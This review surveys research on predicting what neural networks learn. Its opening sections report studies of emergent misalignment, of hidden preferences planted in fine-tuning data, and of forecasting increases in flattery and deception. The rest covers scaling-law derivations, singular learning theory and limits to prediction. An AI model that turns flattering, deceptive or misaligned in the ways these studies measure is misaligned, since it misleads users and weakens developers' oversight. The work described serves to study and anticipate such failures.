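Changing the format of a training set without changing its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The form of the test questions helps to explain this, since most of them resembled requests for advice more than requests for code.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) likewise found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could explain 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in later scores. They also tried several learning-rate schedules, but none gave clearly less misalignment for the same training loss. In this case at least, the data seems to have mattered more than the details of the training procedure.

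### Forecasting a hidden preference

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict subliminal effects. They averaged the model's activity over the training examples and added a multiple of that average to its activity while it answered questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" The change in its answers was their forecast of what fine-tuning would do. For Qwen3-14B, an open model, they compared forecasts for four datasets that each contained a hidden preference:

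| Hidden preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

A keyword search and a reading of the data by GPT-4o found no sign of any of the preferences, so even these rough forecasts contain information that neither method found. The forecasts were close for pandas and the UK. For Reagan, the forecast got the direction right but missed a near-total change in behaviour, and for New York City it got the direction wrong. Answers naming New York also fell to 0.8% after fine-tuning on ordinary data, so something other than the hidden preference probably caused the fall.

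The researchers also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result. Someone making a real forecast wouldn't know which multiple to use.

### New models and new datasets

The most demanding test so far used models and datasets that the forecaster had never seen. Chen, Lee and colleagues (*Alignment Forecasting*, 2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery and deception. For each combination, the forecaster had to estimate the probability that fine-tuning would make the behaviour significantly more common. The researchers reserved the five strongest models and some of the datasets for the final test.

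Their forecaster uses an AI auditor to search the dataset for harmful patterns. A second step scores how consistently the data pushes towards the behaviour being forecast, and how strongly it pushes towards bad behaviour of any kind. A simple formula combines these two scores with how often the behaviour increased in earlier experiments and how common it was in the model before fine-tuning. The researchers fitted the formula to the results of earlier fine-tuning runs.

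Given one case in which the behaviour increased and one in which it didn't, this forecaster gives the first a higher probability 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leading language models given only a description of the case and 100 training examples scored between 48% and 65%. The model due for fine-tuning scored 45% when it made the forecast itself. The forecaster also did better than language models that could see how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data.

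The forecasts are useful but far from certain. Their mean squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for giving every test case a probability of 22%, the approximate share in which the behaviour increased. The datasets had only 1,000 examples each, and the researchers measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions. Using the forecasts to remove suspicious examples usually improved models' results on those questions, but it was unclear whether the models behaved better in open conversation.

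Developers can also use such methods to look for effects they haven't thought of. In post-training, a model often learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) search for features of the model's activity that distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones. This helped them discover that training on Dolci, a widely used open dataset, made a model easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

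### What a reader of the data is missing

These experiments distinguish two reasons a person might fail to foresee a behaviour. With emergent misalignment, the cause is visible in the training text, but its consequences aren't obvious. Chen and colleagues' forecaster relies mostly on an AI's reading of that text, and hardly at all on information about the model. It probably does better than a direct guess because it uses earlier experiments to set how much weight to give each sign, whereas the researchers in the 2025 survey had no such record.

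Predicting the effects of subliminal learning requires knowing the starting network, however well the forecaster understands the data. The same list of numbers could make one network prefer cats and another avoid them, as in the example with one weight. In fine-tuning, engineers already have both the data and the starting network, so they may be able to predict the effect. Current methods often predict the direction of such effects correctly, but they can badly misjudge the size.

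Such behaviour is harder to predict at the start of pretraining, when the network has no representation of evil or of cats that a developer could use to assess the data. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona directions form early in pretraining and can still change a model's behaviour after post-training. A developer might therefore be able to use an early checkpoint to assess the remaining data. Chen and colleagues suggest testing forecasts of this kind, but their results cover only fine-tuning.

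## What a theory able to forecast abilities would need

Most of the forecasts so far extend measurements that someone had already made, such as the scores of smaller models or the results of earlier fine-tuning. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as normal for the field. The equations of training are fully specified, but precise theoretical predictions are often unavailable, so researchers look for regularities instead. A regularity is little help when every smaller model fails at a task, or when a developer changes the data or the optimiser. A theory that calculated abilities from the engineers' choices would still work in those cases. It would need six parts:

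| What the theory must supply | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The structure in natural data | Statistics of word pairs, and of how the influence of earlier words fades with distance | A description of the patterns that make a particular skill learnable from ordinary text |
| Equations for training | Exact solutions for linear networks, and average paths for small networks trained on the whole dataset at every update | Equations for AdamW with random batches on a transformer |
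| A definition of a feature | The working assumption that features are directions in the activity | A definition that different researchers could apply with the same result |
| A map from features to abilities | Mechanisms that researchers have worked out by hand for a few tasks | A general way to calculate a test score from the features |
| The scale or time at which a network learns each ability | A formula for when induction heads form, and a rough rule that common skills come first | The same for abilities that combine many features |
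| The spread across seeds | Success rates measured in small models | A way to calculate the success rate without training |

### Following addition through the chain

Multi-digit addition is an easy case for such a theory because, unlike most abilities, it has an exact definition of the right answer. Simon and colleagues invite the reader to write a function that tells cats from dogs using pixel values, and say that people invented deep learning because this is difficult.

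Suppose a model writes the answer to a sum one digit at a time, starting from the left. To write each digit correctly, it has to compute whether the columns further right produce a carry. There is a carry if the digits in the next column add up to 10 or more, and none if they add up to 8 or less. If they add up to exactly 9, the carry depends on the column after that. In 4,237 + 5,487, the thousands add up to 9, so the model has to add the hundreds to determine that the answer begins with 9 and not with 10.

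With random digits, a column adds up to 9 about 10% of the time. A model that looked only one column to the right could therefore determine the whole answer in about 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ of all n-digit sums. That is 73% of four-digit sums, 48% of eight-digit sums and 14% of twenty-digit sums.

A forecaster would want to know how many sums the training text contains, how long the numbers are and how often a column adds up to 9. Sums written with a plus sign are easy to count, but a model may also learn addition from receipts, tables and computer code, and nobody has a description of ordinary text that covers all of these.

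Text does have simpler regularities. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how much word order at a given distance helps a language model predict a later word. Across ten collections of speech and writing from six language families, the benefit was roughly inversely proportional to the distance, so word order 100 words back helps about a tenth as much as word order 10 words back. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) relates a mathematical model of language to two older laws, one for how often each word occurs and one for how vocabulary grows with text length. These regularities are averages over all kinds of text, so we can't use them to work out how much a digit in the next column helps with a sum.

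The equations for training would have to show how fast the sums change the weights. Sums are rare in most text, so it matters how the optimiser treats rare examples. To study such effects, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, replaced the square root in Adam's formula with an adjustable power p:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (v̂ₜ + ε)ᵖ

If each weight's step is proportional to m̂/v̂^p, then p = ½ gives essentially Adam, and with p = 0 the squared gradients have no effect. If two weights have the same m̂ but v̂ is 1 for the first and 0.0001 for the second, the second weight's step is 100 times as large as the first's with p = ½, but only 10 times as large with p = ¼.

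Comparing networks at the same training loss removed most of the effect of the learning rate, but p still affected how the updates were divided among the weights. In a network trained to classify photographs, a larger p reduced the loss on most images but could increase it on the hardest ones. Two networks with the same loss may therefore differ on the rare examples that an ability depends on. These were diagnostic measurements on small networks and can't yet be used to calculate the difference beforehand.

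The definition of a feature matters because networks can add in different ways. One network might represent "this column produces a carry" as a direction in its activity. Another might place numbers on circles, as the network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock did, and have no such direction. Unless researchers agree on what counts as the carry feature, they can't check a forecast that it will form by update 10,000.

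Even a complete list of a model's features wouldn't be enough to predict its test score. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how Pythia-1B closes brackets. With four types of bracket, the finished model supplied the right closing bracket only 59.5% of the time. But 77% of its errors were opening brackets, which are also legal at most of the tested positions. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time. The model had learned much more about matching brackets than its score suggested. Similarly, a model that can add might fail a test because it responds to "15 + 23 =" with another exercise.

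A theory would also have to explain sudden improvements. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites experiments in which many attention heads gradually learned to continue repeated patterns, but their combined effect was a sharp jump in the score. A forecaster might therefore predict the growth of every feature correctly and still miss the jump.

The theory would then have to combine the learning times of all these features, including the ones needed for long runs of 9s. It would also have to forecast a probability, since Zhao, Qin and colleagues found that only some random seeds produced models that learned to add longer numbers.

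### Predicting a scaling law from the text

Researchers have come closest to completing such a calculation for the loss. The exponent in a scaling law determines how quickly the loss falls as the amount of data grows, and researchers normally find it by fitting a curve. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates the exponent for two datasets, assuming that the model is large enough that only the amount of data limits its performance.

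Their argument begins with how far back a model can usefully look. The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls in proportion to n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P, so the model can't detect a real one that is weaker than this. Setting the two equal gives the furthest useful distance:

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

More context makes the next token easier to predict, but with diminishing returns. With n tokens of context, the best possible loss lies above its final limit E by an amount proportional to n^(−γ). If the model quickly learns to use everything within the distance n*, its loss is

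L − E ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

| Dataset | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Fall in L − E from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (simple stories) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 35% |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 28% |

The researchers then trained transformers on different amounts of each dataset. Over most of the range they tested, the measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the margins of error.

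Cagnetta and colleagues could get β from the text alone by counting pairs of tokens, but long contexts almost never repeat, so they had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models. Their estimates of γ were nearly the same for several architectures, which suggests that it is a property of the text. The furthest useful distance in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, and they leave open whether the theory holds for the contexts of over 100,000 tokens that leading models use. They predict how steeply the loss falls, but not how high it starts.

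The formula for n* gives a kind of timetable. With β = 0.88, a model needs about 58 times as much data to use text ten times further back. But the formula depends on the strongest correlations in the whole text, and the connections between the digits of a sum may be much weaker. The theory predicts the loss directly from the data without identifying any features, so we can't use it to tell when a model will learn to add.

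### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues propose a broader theory, which they call learning mechanics. They see five signs that it is emerging:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly.
- Larger networks become simpler in certain limits, such as infinite width.
- Simple laws describe quantities such as the loss and the sharpness.
- Researchers can separate the effects of settings such as the learning rate from the rest of training.
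- Similar behaviour appears across different architectures and datasets.

They want the theory to start from the basic equations of training and make numerical predictions that experiments can check. It would predict aggregate quantities, because they consider a theory that tracks individual weights "all but hopeless".

An aggregate theory could still help to forecast abilities, as the example of the Reynolds number suggests. This number is a fluid's speed times its density times the pipe's width, divided by the fluid's viscosity. For water in a pipe two centimetres wide, it is about 1,000 at 5 centimetres per second, and the flow is smooth. At 50 centimetres per second it is about 10,000, and the flow is normally turbulent. An engineer can predict which kind of flow will occur without calculating the path of each drop. A similar number for neural networks, which nobody has found, might combine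 the frequency of sums in the data with the batch size and the number of layers to predict whether a model will learn to add.

The paper ends with ten open problems that Simon and colleagues expect such a theory to solve in the next decade. Solving some of them would supply parts of the chain, such as a theory of natural data, a formal definition of features and a way to calculate scaling exponents. None of the problems is to predict when a given ability will appear. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They write that learning mechanics is "the farthest from model psychology" on this scale. They could therefore succeed completely and still leave other researchers to work out most of the mapping from features to abilities.

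### Singular learning theory and statistical physics

Singular learning theory offers a more direct explanation of why a network might switch suddenly from one solution to another. It starts from the fact that many settings of the weights compute the same function. Suppose the loss for two weights u and v is (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so within a limited region, the settings with a loss below ε form a strip with an area proportional to √ε. If the loss is u² + v², they form a disc with an area proportional to ε. The learning coefficient λ is the exponent of ε in these areas, ½ for the strip and 1 for the disc. A lower λ means the data constrain the weights less tightly.

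The theory describes Bayesian learning, which considers all settings of the weights and gives more probability to those that fit the data better. With n training examples, it favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ ln n

where L is the loss per example. Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 20, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50. The crude solution wins until there are about 31,000 examples, and the accurate one wins after that. The preferred solution changes abruptly, yet anyone who knew the two losses and the two coefficients could have calculated when.

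*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this idea to grokking and derives formulas for λ in some shallow networks. *Patterning* (2026) adds quantities called susceptibilities, which connect the data to the structure inside a network. But in real training, AdamW follows a single path through the weights, so it may switch solutions at a different point than the theory predicts or never find the better one.

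The geometry of the loss has so far been only a partial guide to what each part of a language model does. Ji and colleagues studied all 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers of Pythia-1B at 154 checkpoints. They measured how steeply the loss rose when they disturbed each part's weights, and how much the model's predictions about brackets changed when they removed the part. The two measures tended to change together, with a median rank correlation of 0.51, but this largely reflected a trend across the whole model, so it didn't identify the parts that were learning to match brackets. Other geometric measures were more specific to individual parts. All of these measures require checkpoints from the run, so at best they could provide a warning during training.

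Huang and Deng review the statistical physics approach, which treats the loss as an energy, the weights as interacting particles and the noise from random batches as something like a temperature. The approach combines the geometry of the loss, the theory of very wide networks and the study of training as a random process. Physicists can often use a few large-scale quantities to predict when a material will change phase, and researchers hope to do the same for learning.

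The analogy is limited, because a network may or may not change sharply from barely adjusting its features to actively learning them, depending on the model. Huang and Deng consider the effects of limited width and limited data the main open problem beyond the idealised theory. Simon and colleagues regard this approach as essentially the same project as their own, and singular learning theory as a project with the same goal but different tools. None of the three approaches yet has a method for forecasting when a language model will learn a chosen ability.

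### Is such a theory a realistic goal?

Simon and colleagues disagree with people who conclude, after decades of research, that there is no theory of neural networks to find. They point out that large networks are recent, that the field now has many more people, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Experiments are also unusually easy, because researchers can record every weight and gradient. These are good reasons to keep looking, but most of the progress Simon and colleagues describe concerns the loss and the course of training, so it gives us less reason to expect a theory of abilities soon.

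Language models may also be too complicated for any theory built from first principles. Simon and colleagues agree that explaining language models this way will take a long time, but point out that theories of single parts are already useful. One such theory lets engineers reuse a narrow network's learning rate on a wide one.

Forecasting an ability is harder because every part of the theory has to be right. If a theory had six parts, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, all six would be right only 26% of the time. Forecasters could avoid some of these errors by measuring what they can't derive. For instance, they might find the features in a small network and use theory only to predict when a larger one will learn them.

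Simon and colleagues argue that we need a theory of both data and networks, in reply to another objection, that a theory of data would be enough. The work on scaling exponents supports them. The predicted exponent depends only on the text, but Cagnetta and colleagues expect the prediction to fail for shallow networks, which can't learn quickly enough to use long contexts.

Some people think that AI will work out the theory before humans do. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues thought it more likely that human scientists working with AI would make the breakthroughs. That became less certain in October, when an unreleased OpenAI model solved or made substantial progress on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A single agent produced almost all of these results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field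 Already In Shock* (2026).

AI is already helping with deep learning theory. *Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data* (2026) used Claude models for mathematical derivations, among other things. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (2026) used AI to help formulate its claims and write its proofs. It gives the first convergence rate for gradient descent that holds for any width, depth, starting weights and dataset. With a suitable learning rate, the smallest squared gradient reached in T updates shrinks at least in proportion to 1/T^(1/L), where L is the number of layers.

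This theorem is very general, but halving its guaranteed limit on the gradient takes 2ᴸ times as many updates for a network with L layers, which is four times as many for two layers and about a billion times as many for thirty. We also can't tell from a small gradient what the network has learned, only that training has nearly stopped. So proving theorems may no longer be the main obstacle. A human or an AI must first find assumptions that are simple enough to reason from and close enough to real text and real networks, then test them by experiment.

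### Limits in principle

Some obstacles might remain even with a perfect theory. Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility, like Bedau's weak emergence, is the idea that we can find out what some systems will do only by simulating every step. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) replies that whether a system is like this depends on the level of description, since a gas is predictable even though its molecules aren't.

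*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) considers an observer who lacks the computing power to apply a system's rule many times and so needs another description of the system. In the Game of Life, for example, someone who recognises a glider can predict where it will be after 400 steps without updating every cell. It might therefore be possible to predict a network's abilities without running every step of training, even if its individual weights can't be predicted that way.

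Sensitivity to training settings is a different kind of limit. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a network with 16 hidden units using many combinations of learning rates for its two layers. Each image of the results covers almost 17 million combinations, coloured by whether training converged or diverged. The boundary between the two regions was fractal, with new detail appearing at finer and finer scales over a range of more than ten billion to one. This happened in all six versions of the experiment, including one with random batches and one with a linear network. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) studies similar boundaries in transformers of the kind used for language models.

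Extra precision helps less near a fractal boundary than near a smooth one. If the boundary has dimension D, the share of settings for which an error of size δ could change the outcome is proportional to δ^(2−D). A smooth line has dimension 1, so making the error a hundred times smaller makes this share a hundred times smaller. Sohl-Dickstein measured dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98. The same reduction in error makes the share only about eight times smaller at 1.55 and 9% smaller at 1.98. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) shows that even simple ripples in a loss function can produce such boundaries, but no theory yet predicts when they will.

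It is easy to predict whether training will converge when the settings are away from the boundary between convergence and divergence. Sohl-Dickstein notes that the best settings tend to lie near this boundary, so the difficulty of prediction there matters in practice. But the difficulty is in predicting whether training breaks down, and two runs that both succeed may still learn the same abilities.

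Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, argue for a stronger limit on prediction. In what they call riddled basins, every starting point that leads to one solution has others arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere, so none is far enough from the boundary for its outcome to be certain. In a network with only four weights, halving the chance of predicting the wrong solution would require knowing the starting weights nearly 6,000 times as precisely.

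Signs of the same pattern appeared across about 500,000 networks, including some trained with AdamW. In the main example, a 12-layer network trained on handwritten digits with many wrong labels, better precision made no measurable difference. In about 48% of cases, changing the last bit of the stored numbers changed which hidden units ended up inactive. Yet networks that started almost identically disagreed on only about 2.9% of their predictions, so for many abilities it may not matter which solution a network reaches. Smaller learning rates made the outcome reproducible, but the networks then trained less well.

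Other limits help us forecast what a network will learn. In sparse parity, where the answer depends on a few unknown bits, any method that learns only from averages over the data, such as gradients, needs either very precise averages or very many of them. Zhao covers results of this kind, which don't depend on unproved conjectures about computation. The number of averages required grows with the number of possible sets of bits. For three relevant bits, lengthening the input from 16 bits to 1,000 raises the number of sets from 560 to about 166 million. We can therefore predict that a network will learn the larger task slowly unless the data also contain easier examples or other hints.

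### A test of the theory

The most convincing evidence for such a theory would be a forecast published before training. For addition, it would state the data, the architecture and the optimiser, and define success precisely, perhaps as getting at least 90% of 1,000 new eight-digit sums right without tools. It would then give the share of seeds that will succeed at each model size:

| Parameters | Forecast share of successful runs |
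|---|---|
| 100 million | 10% |
| 200 million | 60% |
| 400 million | 95% |

This invented example shows how many runs a test would need. Suppose researchers train 20 models with 200 million parameters each. If the true success rate is 60%, between 8 and 16 of them will succeed about 96% of the time. If it is 10%, the chance of 8 or more successes is about 0.04%. A single run would prove little, because it could succeed or fail under either rate.

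Nobody can afford to train 20 copies of the largest models. For one large run, the forecaster could instead give probabilities for a hundred abilities, including some that probably won't appear. If the forecasts are accurate, about 30% of the abilities given a 30% chance should appear. This test is weaker than it looks, because the abilities aren't independent, and one unusually good run could produce many of them at once.

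The forecast should also beat a simple extrapolation from smaller models, especially where all of those models score zero. To show that the forecast's accuracy comes from the theory, the researchers could then change the training setup, for example by removing half of the sums from the data or replacing AdamW with Muon, and publish a new forecast before training again. A theory that included the data and the optimiser should predict how much the success rate will change, while a curve fitted to the old runs gives no basis for predicting this.
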